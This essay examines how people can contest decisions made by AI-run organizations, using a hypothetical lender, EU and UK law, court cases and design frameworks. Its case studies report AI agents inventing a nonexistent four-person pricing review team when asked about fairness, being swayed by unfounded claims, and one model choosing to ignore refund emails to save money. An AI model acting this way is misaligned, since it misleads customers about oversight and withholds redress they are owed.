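# Contestability by design: letting affected people challenge the decisions of AI-run organizations

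## What it means to contest a decision made by an AI-run organization

Contestation means challenging a decision, with reasons, before someone who can change it. Students do it when they appeal a grade, and dismissed workers do it when they take an employer to a tribunal. Lawyers, designers and governments have tried to work out how people should contest decisions that companies and public agencies hand to software. European Union data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. In 2019 the Australian government proposed an ethics framework for artificial intelligence (AI) that made contestability a separate principle. It said that anyone affected by an algorithm should have "an efficient process" for challenging its use or output. Supporters of contestability by design go further and would build ways to challenge decisions into a system, and into the organization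 around it, from the start.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what companies, universities, public bodies and individuals wrote to the Australian government about its draft AI ethics framework. Of the 116 published submissions, 65 touched on contestability or redress. Those who wrote them disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it exists to protect individuals, and they mostly imagined the procedures that people already use to challenge human decisions.

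Both assumptions are harder to maintain once AI does more than make individual decisions. An organization can also give AI control of its rules, aims and complaints process. Can the people it affects then keep humans in charge by challenging what it does, or can they only get individual errors corrected?

### A lender run by AI agents

AI agents run a hypothetical consumer lender that has human shareholders and almost no human managers. An agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as email, databases and payment systems. The lender's policy agents decide who qualifies for credit and on what terms. Its application agents apply that policy to each request, and its complaints agents answer people who dislike the result. A woman asks to borrow 800 euros to repair her car and gets a refusal within seconds.

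An applicant who is refused a loan has several options, but most of them don't contest the decision. For example, she can ask why she was refused, but learning that her income is too low doesn't get her the loan. Lyons and colleagues therefore treat explanation as only part of contestability, which also needs a way to submit a challenge and a process for reviewing the decision.

She can also change her own circumstances and apply again, which computer scientists call recourse. One toolkit that Lyons and colleagues describe produces a "flipset", a list of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. Her list might include paying off a credit card before she reapplies. That is useful if the refusal was correct, but if the lender has her income wrong, she would be changing her finances to make up for someone else's mistake.

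She can also go to a competitor. If enough people leave, the policy agents might rethink, but she doesn't have to give reasons for leaving, nobody hears her case, and the refusal stays on file. Leaving is also only an option if another lender will accept her.

A loan applicant may have ticked a box accepting automated decisions, but that does not show whether a particular decision was right. Nor does a fair appeal show that she agreed to the lender's power over her. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes this point about online platforms, some of which have set up appeals and court-like boards. Such procedures can justify how a company uses its power to moderate speech, but they do not explain why it should hold that power.

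### Case, rule and course

Suppose the woman earns 2,400 euros a month but the lender's records show 1,400. Her objection is a challenge to a case, because she doesn't need to dispute the lender's policy. A payslip should settle the matter.

Now suppose the records are right, and she fell short because the policy deducts points from anyone living in her postcode, where past borrowers defaulted more often. The application agents have done what the policy requires, so sending a payslip won't help. She has to challenge the rule by arguing that it is unfair to judge her by her neighbours. If she wins, the result changes for everyone in the postcode, including people who never complained.

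A challenge to the organization's course is harder to picture as an appeal. The policy agents calculate that loans under 1,000 euros cost more to service than they earn, and the lender stops offering them. Nobody receives a refusal they could appeal, because the form no longer offers these loans. People who object are challenging the lender's purpose. They may include people who have never borrowed from it, such as a garage owner whose customers can no longer pay for repairs. An affected person is anyone whose interests a decision changes, whether or not they are a customer.

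An article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit (2021) drew a similar distinction for algorithms, asking whether people may contest the data, the outcome of a process that the algorithm followed correctly, or the use of the algorithm in the first place. The last is close to a challenge to the course, but the lender could replace all its agents with loan officers and still abandon small loans. The article's example was the grading of British students in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set final grades. Students had no process for appealing. They protested, critics raised concerns about socioeconomic discrimination, and teachers' assessments replaced the algorithmic grades. This challenge to a rule succeeded through public pressure on a regulator run by people.

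### From one automated decision to an AI-run organization

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the decisions, including setting the rules and handling complaints. The lender is an example. In an ordinary bank, a model scores applications and a loan officer decides. Without the officer, the bank makes solely automated decisions, but managers still choose the thresholds and read the complaints. If AI gradually takes over those tasks and hiring too, the bank at some point becomes AI-run. Nearly all research on contestation concerns organizations closer to the ordinary bank. So far, only a handful of small, unusual businesses have been AI-run.

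In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while the safety startup Andon Labs stocked the fridges. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company put another agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive. A customer who felt wronged could write to Claudius, and Claudius could ask Cash for permission to be lenient. Cash denied over a hundred of these requests and granted about eight times as many, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled.

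On those numbers a complaint was well worth making, but the agents also gave way to bad arguments. One employee alleged, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness caused many of these problems. It adds that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the same model powered both. That makes Cash a doubtful choice for hearing appeals. Anthropic also reported that, in the first phase, Claudius kept one bad price after a customer pointed it out, and agreed with another objection to its pricing without reliably learning from it.

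Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines managed by AI, but real redress came from people. The startup's staff handled refunds by hand, and when they stopped responding for a while, customers waited and the chief executive agent filled its notes with apocalyptic language about blocked payments. In an incident more directly about contestation, a member of the Andon Labs team worried that prices favoured the host company's employees and asked who made sure prices were fair to everyone. The agent described a pricing team of four, including a compliance officer, and said at least two of them reviewed every change. When asked for names, it gave four, but none of these people existed. A customer who believed the answer would have thought an independent check was already in place.

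AI systems that run businesses also vary in how generous they are. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. In one run, the model reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. No real customer lost anything, but the contrast with Cash's generosity suggests that a customer with no enforceable claim depends on which model is in charge.

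Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses to run. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm and hires its staff. In San Francisco, the startup signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the workers for the shop, Andon Market.

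Accounts differ on how independently the AI agent Luna runs its San Francisco store. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the company's businesses operate without human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, posted under Luna's name, lists stock orders and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand, along with a checkout tool failure that went straight to a human "Board". An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions.

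The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, falls somewhere between these accounts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

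That worker could take a grievance to Andon Labs, because it, and not Luna, is the legal employer. A customer is in a weaker position. Shoppers have to buy through Luna by telephone, even when a human clerk is at the counter, so a complaint about a price or a faulty product would presumably start with Luna too. A customer could also write to Andon Labs or sue it, like any other company. In a statement quoted by blooloop, the lab promised that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone "for now", but predicted that humans will not be able to stay in the loop as this work continues. In September 2026 it opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform behind these businesses, so that others can run companies on it. Nothing guarantees that those companies will have an attentive human owner whom workers and customers can reach.

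### The steps of a challenge

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an idealized challenge into six steps. These are a useful checklist for the lender, because a challenge can fail at any step.

The applicant can't contest a decision unless she knows it was made. She will know if she is refused a loan, but with the postcode penalty she may get the loan at a worse rate and never hear of the penalty. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute that American states using algorithms had also failed to notify people of decisions, explained them poorly and given too little information about how to appeal.

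A person contesting a decision also needs to know the reasons for it. In a 2014 lawsuit, seven Houston teachers and their union argued successfully that their school district had denied them due process by using an algorithmic performance score to end their contracts. According to Pursuit, the teachers could not work out how the score was calculated because the company behind it treated its equations and source code as trade secrets.

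Once she has the reasons, she looks for grounds to challenge the decision. Diakopoulos separates an explanation of how a decision came about ("Your income is below the threshold") from a justification of why it is acceptable ("The threshold protects borrowers from debts they cannot afford"). She can dispute the facts in the explanation, such as the wrong income figure, or challenge the justification by appealing to a better norm, as she would have to with the postcode penalty.

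Next she makes her argument, which requires finding out where to send it. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Many had received no instructions for appealing, and some never got a response.

Somebody must then hear the argument, and this is where the lender departs most from the ideal. In Diakopoulos's scheme, the AI system may defend its decision before the dispute is resolved, but Diakopoulos holds that AI systems cannot and should not referee such disputes. At the lender, a complaints agent both defends the refusal and rules on it. The woman has not reached anyone outside the system she is complaining about, though if the agent has the authority to reverse the refusal, she has in a thin sense reached someone who can change the decision.

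The last step is the remedy. This can mean reversing the decision or paying compensation, but also redesigning the system, abandoning it, or changing how the organization governs it. Abiri likewise asks for remedies that repair both outcomes and rules. Organizations have reasons to stop at the remedies that change the least. Diakopoulos lists tactics from a study of dozens of real disputes, including withholding information, delay and strategic concession. The lender could make such a concession by approving the woman's 800 euros and keeping the postcode penalty for everyone else.

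### What human direction would require

Human direction means that people set an organization's aims and can change them. The power to catch and correct its mistakes is more limited. Even if the lender's appeals worked perfectly, with a person reviewing every disputed refusal within a day and fixing every wrong income figure, the policy agents could still end small loans next month, and the reviewers would find no mistake to correct.

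An AI-run organization can also be under human direction when the people it affects have little ability to contest its decisions. Andon Labs gave Luna, the AI that runs Andon Market, the aim of making a profit and can presumably give it another. The market's owners therefore have some control over it, even if its customers can contest very little. Supporters and sceptics of contestation disagree about whether affected people should share that power, and whether a right to challenge could give them a share. Some republican political theorists see the ability to challenge power as a protection against domination, by which they mean living under a power one does not control. A sceptic would answer that people who can only object still depend on someone else to choose the organization's aims.

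Evidence from grading, school employment and content moderation can inform that argument, but it comes from organizations that people lead. When British students objected to their grades, officials could drop the algorithm and had to worry about public anger. At the lender, the objection would go to a complaints agent, and the policy agents would decide whether to change the policy unless the shareholders or a regulator stepped in.

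## The legal view: a right to challenge automated decisions

The lender's complaints agent hears the woman only because somebody set it up to do so, and the policy agents could switch it off if complaints became expensive. A legal right would require the lender to hear her even when it costs money, and would let her go to a regulator or a court if it refused.

A French statute of 1978 restricted decisions based solely on a computer-generated profile of a person, and a 1995 directive spread the idea across the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, added an explicit right to contest such decisions.

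### The case for a legal right

Two American law professors, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, make the fullest argument for a right to challenge automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals at the time mostly dealt with AI systems as a whole, for example through assessments before a company uses them. Kaminski and Urban wanted individuals to be able to contest decisions as well. They modelled this right on due process, the constitutional principle that a government must give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes something important from them.

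How much of a hearing someone deserves depends on the stakes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much a better one would help and what it would cost. The woman has a good claim by that measure, because she may need the car for work, the lender has her income wrong, and reading a payslip takes a minute. A shopper who got the wrong discount voucher has a poor claim because they stand to lose so little.

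One argument for a right to contest decisions is that it can make them more accurate, because affected people know things the organization doesn't. An auditor who tests the lender's model on ten thousand old applications can estimate how often it misjudges borrowers, but will probably miss the one record that lists 1,400 euros instead of 2,400, an error the woman would spot at once.

Another argument, from dignity, is that someone who loses a loan, a job or a benefit is owed reasons and a chance to answer them, even if the decision was correct. This argument matters more as AI improves. If the lender's agents judge credit risk better than any human reviewer, a hearing will correct fewer mistakes and may introduce some, which weakens the argument from accuracy but not the one from dignity. The argument from dignity doesn't settle whether a hearing before a complaints agent would be enough.

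American constitutional due process binds governments, not private lenders, so a right against companies needs a statute. Kaminski and Urban point out that the United States already has some. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit card customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90, and the statute lists what counts as a billing error. The GDPR has much less of this detail. Kaminski and Urban therefore distinguish laws that set precise procedures from those that set only a general standard, and laws that give people grounds on which they can win from those that give them only a hearing. Without such grounds, a borrower may get a full hearing and still be refused.

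The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu reaches a similar position from the text of the GDPR. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation. In *The Right to Contest Automated Decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), Bayamlıoğlu treats the right to contest as the more important provision, and concludes from it that an organization must disclose what people need to challenge a decision.

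That is often different from the computer code. In an earlier article, *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018), Bayamlıoğlu listed the data that went into the decision, the norms built into the system, the context and further consequences of the decision, and the people or bodies accountable for it. For the woman, these would be the income figure, the postcode penalty, the refusal's effect on her credit record, and the name of someone accountable for the result. She could read every parameter of the lender's model without learning any of them.

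An individual right to challenge decisions puts work on people who may have little time or money for it. Kaminski and Urban reply that they want this right in addition to regulation of whole systems. That answers the objection that they would leave everything to individuals, but it doesn't make an appeal any easier to bring.

### Article 22, clause by clause

In Europe, Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's recitals, introductory passages that guide its interpretation, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which closely matches the woman's case. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a prohibition, so a lender can violate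 it even if no borrower invokes it.

Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and also protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, and lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means there. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the test is whether a less intrusive method would work. An applicant could argue that automation is merely convenient, since loan officers can decide on loans. The lender would reply that people can't review thousands of applications in seconds, and the authorities accept that sheer volume can make routine human involvement impractical. Consent looks like a weaker basis because the GDPR requires people to give it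 freely, and a borrower who can't get a loan without consenting has little freedom to refuse.

Under paragraph 3, an organization that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention from the organization, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide the safeguards, and in SCHUFA the court said that these safeguards include the same rights.

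Under paragraph 4, organizations may base these decisions on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. They need suitable safeguards in both cases.

Other parts of the GDPR set out some of the procedure. The lender must tell the woman within a month what it has done about her request, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. It can't normally charge her. If her request fails, she can complain to the data protection authority, sue, and claim compensation for damage. The authority can order the lender to stop processing data in a particular way, or fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 22 doesn't specify how the lender must conduct the review, whether the refusal stands in the meantime, or what would show that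 the refusal was wrong.

### Contesting and human intervention

Claudio Sarra, an Italian legal philosopher, argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020) that an organization doesn't comply just by having an employee look at the file again. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision separately, so contesting has to add something. For Sarra, it adds an exchange of arguments in which the person challenges the grounds of the decision and the organization has to answer the objections or change the decision.

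Suppose an employee opens the woman's file, sees that the model applied the policy correctly to an income of 1,400 euros, and confirms the refusal. She has had human intervention. If the employee also files her letter, she has expressed her point of view. But nobody has answered her argument that the figure is wrong. Sarra concludes that designers have to prepare for this kind of exchange, because a system that can't give grounds for its decision leaves her nothing to challenge.

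Paragraph 3 doesn't expressly require a reasoned reply, so this remains an interpretation. The Court of Justice later gave it some support in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which linked the right to an explanation with the ability to contest a decision.

Sarra's distinction is useful for AI-run organizations, which the GDPR's drafters did not have in mind. An AI complaints agent might be good at the exchange of arguments. It could read the payslip, notice the discrepancy and explain its answer at any hour, perhaps better than a tired clerk, but it can't supply human intervention. A lender that uses the contract or consent exception therefore has to keep at least one person who can change its decisions on individual loans, though the law doesn't require that person to have any say over the lending policy.

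### Decisions that fall outside the article

Article 22 covers less than its opening words suggest, because it applies only to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer seriously considers the model's recommendation before refusing a loan, the applicant can't contest the refusal under this article. Oddly, she may therefore have a stronger right to contest a fully automated refusal than one made by an officer who usually agrees with the model.

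The effect on her must also be significant. A refused mortgage clearly qualifies, but a badly chosen advertisement normally doesn't. Whether a slightly higher interest rate based on a postcode qualifies would probably depend on the sum. The article protects only natural persons, so companies can't use it. Police use of personal data comes under a separate directive.

Article 22 also applies only to decisions about a particular person. When the policy agents stop offering loans under 1,000 euros, they might not use any individual's data, and they don't decide on anyone's application.

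### Scores and token reviewers

Organizations can divide a decision so that none of them seems to have automated it. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a large credit agency. She asked the agency how it had scored her. It disclosed her score and its general method, but not how it weighted the information, and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

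The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refused loan. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency that could explain it would have no duties under Article 22.

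The ruling settles who must answer for an influential score but doesn't specify how influential the score has to be, so it may or may not cover a bank that treats the score as one factor among several. The court also left German judges to decide whether a national statute authorised the scoring, though it expressed serious doubts about that statute.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases where a company did employ human reviewers. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had brought the cases with support from a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and said these decisions were not automated because a risk team in Kraków had looked at the cases. The court was not persuaded that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers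 had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their accounts.

The court also ruled that some of the systems that allocated rides, set fares and scored drivers for fraud counted as automated decision-making, and ordered the companies to explain how those systems worked. It held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. These orders gave drivers information they could use in a challenge, but did not guarantee that the challenge would succeed.

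The Amsterdam reasoning would cause problems for an AI-run lender that hires a human only for appearances. Suppose one employee has to confirm 4,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, or about one every seven seconds. A court that asked what this employee knew, and whether the applicants had a hearing, would very likely call the refusals solely automated. Judges look at how much influence the human actually had, but they may have trouble finding this out in an AI-run organization, because the AI systems themselves would produce most of the records.

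### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have kept the right to contest automated decisions, but replaced the right not to be subject to them with a statement that organizations may make them in the same three situations. It also said that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

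The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) records the Commission's statement that it did not intend to weaken protections. The new opening mostly changes the emphasis, since the list of exceptions would stay the same. It could still matter in doubtful cases, where a court might read exceptions to a prohibition more narrowly than conditions on a permission. The clarification about contracts would have a more direct effect. The lender would no longer have to explain why it doesn't employ loan officers, and the prohibition would rule out few automated decisions in consumer credit. Borrowers would then depend almost entirely on contesting decisions afterwards.

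Member states at least partly resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, found that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. In a second article, *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed the removal of what it called a proposal to weaken Article 22.

Part of the Commission's idea survived. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, kept the clarification on contracts in a recital about Article 22. A later compromise by the Council of the EU (2026), dated 21 May, restored the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also kept two sentences from the February text. One says that an organization may automate a decision even if a human could make it, and the other that it should choose the least intrusive of several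 equally effective automated methods. A recital can't create an exception by itself, but the lender's lawyers would quote this one. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed the presidency's simplifications of the GDPR. The list did not include Article 22, and the note left the recital unchanged.

The governments were due to agree on a position that month, but Germany and several others asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. They agreed on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes how the mandate affects personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, and mentions no change to Article 22. That fits the earlier drafts, but it doesn't settle the mandate's wording, because a short news report could easily leave out a recital.

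The European Parliament has not adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then have to negotiate, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that every line can still change before they agree. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force as of December 2026.

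### Newer laws in Europe and Colorado

Several newer laws cover decisions that Article 22 misses, or take a different approach to the same ones. The EU's AI Act applies to many decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 of the Act lets people ask an organization to explain a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most credit scoring counts as high-risk, and so do many uses of AI in hiring, education and public benefits. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reconsider the decision. The explanation can help someone prepare a challenge, but the right to bring one has to come from another law.

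Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But governments confirmed a set of amendments in May, described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and according to Cornelißen the postponed deadlines have been in force since July. For systems such as credit scoring, the rules that define what is high-risk now start in December 2027. Until then there is little for Article 86 to apply to, so the woman probably can't use it yet.

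The Platform Work Directive goes much further for people who find work through apps. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give written reasons for the most serious ones. Workers or their representatives can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, such as changing or abandoning the automated system if appropriate.

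The Uber drivers in the Amsterdam cases could have used most of these rules. But a directive doesn't normally give people rights they can enforce directly against a private company, so workers in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for their parliament to put the rules into national law.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Unless an organization uses sensitive data, it no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated decision, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for processing the data. After a significant decision, it must tell the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human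 involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Britain has in effect replaced most of the prohibition with a broader right to object afterwards. This might appeal to somebody who trusts contestation, because the safeguards no longer depend on which exception an organization used. But it is a poor exchange for anyone who doubts that people will appeal, because a prohibition also protects borrowers who never complain.

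Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules for the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act on 6 October 2026, covering disclosure, correction and reconsideration. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas. Thornhill gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information", and so has little to challenge. If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or what it inferred.

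Thornhill also asks for protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending, reviewers with authority to change the result, and records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human decision-maker actually considered. Such records would have told the Amsterdam judges some of what they had to guess. Colorado has not adopted these proposals. The list of things the job applicant can question also omits the twelve-month requirement itself.

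| Law | Who may challenge | What | Before whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person the decision is about | A significant, solely automated decision | A human at the organization, then a regulator or court | A new decision; compensation for damage |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person adversely affected by a decision about them | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The organization using the system | An explanation |
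| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | A decision that an automated system made or supported | The platform, then national authorities or courts | Correction or compensation; steps to prevent a repeat |
| UK Act of 2025 | The person the decision is about | A significant, solely automated decision | A human at the organization, then the regulator or a court | A new decision; compensation for damage |
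| Colorado Act | A person who received an adverse decision | The data and the decision | The organization | Correction and reconsideration, with rules still in draft |

### Cases, rules and the course

Nearly everyone in the table has standing because of a decision about them. This works for the woman whose income figure is wrong, since each of these laws would help her find the mistake or have it corrected if it applied where she lives.

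The postcode penalty is harder to challenge. She can attack it when she contests her own refusal, and a reviewer might agree that it is unfair. The lender would then have to look at her application again, but Article 22 doesn't oblige it to reopen her neighbours' applications or drop the penalty. If the penalty falls mainly on an ethnic minority, anti-discrimination law may give her a better argument, separate from her right to contest an automated decision.

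An individual complaint can sometimes help people other than the complainant. OQ's complaint led to a ruling that protects people with credit scores throughout the EU, although the ruling didn't require SCHUFA to change its formula. A data protection authority that receives one complaint can investigate a whole system and order changes, and the GDPR allows non-profit organizations to act on behalf of the people concerned. The AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the authorities, even if they haven't been the subject of a decision. But they have to show that the organization broke the Act, and a harsh lending policy can be legal.

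The Platform Work Directive comes closest to allowing a challenge to a rule. Besides preventing repeated infringements, platforms must involve workers' representatives in regular evaluations of their automated systems and consult them before introducing such a system or substantially changing it. This consultation happens before anyone has lost an account and covers how the system treats everyone, but the platform can still go ahead if the representatives object.

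None of these laws lets people contest the lender's decision to stop making small loans. A banking regulator might object to the decision, and the shareholders could reverse it. The woman could argue that the community needs such loans, but the lender would have no duty to reconsider. The garage owner who loses customers as a result has even less basis for a challenge, since the lender holds no data about him and has never made a decision about him.

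## The design view: building the means of challenge into the system

Suppose the woman has a legal right to contest her refusal, and the lender has hired a reviewer to hear her case. The reviewer opens her file and finds only a score and the word "refused". The system never saved the income figure it used, the policy agents have replaced the model twice since the refusal, and the software has no way to reverse a refusal. The reviewer can't do much with her payslip, even though nobody is obstructing her.

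People who study the design of AI systems conclude from failures like this one that a right exercised after a decision comes too late unless the developers prepared the system for it.

### Why a right to human intervention can fail

*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) presents contestability by design as a response to the weaknesses of a right to human intervention, such as the one in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. It is unclear which decisions the right covers, and people who have it may lack the information they need to use it. The person who intervenes can also make decisions worse. If a lender's reviewer reverses 40% of refusals for men and 20% for women with similar files, the review has added a bias that the model may not have had.

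One safeguard is to compare the results of human review with those of full automation. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly concludes that human oversight in general may fail to protect people, or even leave them worse off, if nobody keeps checking how well it works.

Almada concludes that contestation must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. Almada's minimum, quoted by Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) in *Designing for Contestation*, is that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a decision. The lender in the example fails this test even though it employs a reviewer. The law doesn't specify what its developers should build instead. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that EU rules provide for explanation and contestation but include no guidelines for turning them into system requirements.

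### Five features of a contestable system

The design researcher Kars Alfrink and three colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). They searched papers published between 2016 and 2021 for concrete proposals and sorted them into five features that a system should have and six practices for its developers.

Built-in safeguards limit what an AI system can do on its own. Developers might route each decision through a second automated system, run by someone outside the organization, and send any disagreement to a person. At the lender, the outside system would find 2,400 euros in the woman's tax records where the lender has 1,400, and could stop the refusal before she heard about it. This protects her in a single case. Developers can also program fixed limits, such as a ban on using postcodes. That would settle a dispute about a rule, but the developers would decide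 it themselves, without any challenge.

Interactive control lets people correct or override a decision. Alfrink and colleagues intend it mainly for "human controllers", the staff who operate the system, but an applicant could have some control too. The woman might correct her income on the screen and ask for a new result, which would be the quickest way to challenge the decision in her case. An AI-run lender has hardly any human controllers, so if it adopted this feature, its own agents would probably have the power to override decisions.

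Explanations should tell her that the lender has made a decision, how she can contest it, and why the lender considers it acceptable. Under the framework, there should also be a record of the inputs, the rules and the state of the model at the time of the decision, which the reviewer lacked. Another suggestion is a sandbox where people can change the inputs and see the result. If the woman enters her cousin's postcode and the refusal turns into an approval, she has discovered the postcode penalty. Explanations can therefore help people prepare a challenge to a case or to a rule.

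Human review and intervention requests let her argue her case to a person, who needs the authority and the ability to change the decision. Third parties can make requests on her behalf. The framework also recommends that groups be able to contest decisions together, and that organizations publish past appeals so that people can find others in the same position. If fifty people in her postcode filed requests together, they could challenge the lending rule itself and not just the decision in her case, provided that the reviewer has some say over lending policy as well as individual loans.

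Tools for scrutiny are mostly documents and performance data that let outsiders examine the system as a whole. They should show how the organization's objectives lead to its requirements and then to its code. A consumer association could use them to learn how much the postcode penalty improves predictions and whom it hurts, and then challenge the rule. Of the design features, these tools come closest to addressing the lender's overall direction, because the documents might reveal that the policy agents drop any loan that costs more to service than it earns. But the association only learns what it might object to, and the lender doesn't have to reconsider its aims.

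### Six practices for developers

The features work mostly on finished decisions. The practices cover the whole life of the system, and developers carry out most of them.

| Practice | Stage | What it involves | Who takes part besides the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards set in advance | Planning | Assessing likely harm; deciding who may contest what; certification | Certifying bodies |
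| Agonistic development | Planning, design and choice of data | Open argument about data, values and the model | Affected people or their representatives |
| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Testing for bias; collecting feedback and revising | Affected people; staff who will operate the system |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Daily use | Watching for unfair results; learning from appeals | Applicants and staff, through their objections |
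| Risk mitigation | Throughout | Teaching people what the system can and can't do | Operators and other users |
| Third-party oversight | Throughout | Audits; confidential inspection of data and models | Regulators and civil society groups |

Agonistic political theory, associated with Chantal Mouffe, treats conflict as a normal part of democratic life. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) names agonism as the political ideal behind contestable AI. Alfrink and colleagues therefore don't expect participants to agree about the system. Participants only need to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements, and the outcome stays provisional.

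People from the woman's neighbourhood could object to the lender's use of postcodes before anyone was refused a loan because of it. The garage owner, who gets no hearing under the laws on automated decisions, could join them, because agonistic development includes people whom a system affects indirectly.

Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that their framework synthesizes proposals from a small sample of papers, many of which describe ideas that nobody had validated in practice. They left testing the framework itself to later work. They expect it to hold up well in local government, where they do much of their own research and where citizens have at least nominal democratic control over the organization.

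An AI-run lender has no voters, and it may have no development stage. If the policy agents adjust the model every night, the neighbours can't debate each change before it takes effect unless someone makes the agents wait. The delay would probably have to be a built-in safeguard, such as a rule that no new criterion takes effect for 60 days.

### Why a challenge needs a norm

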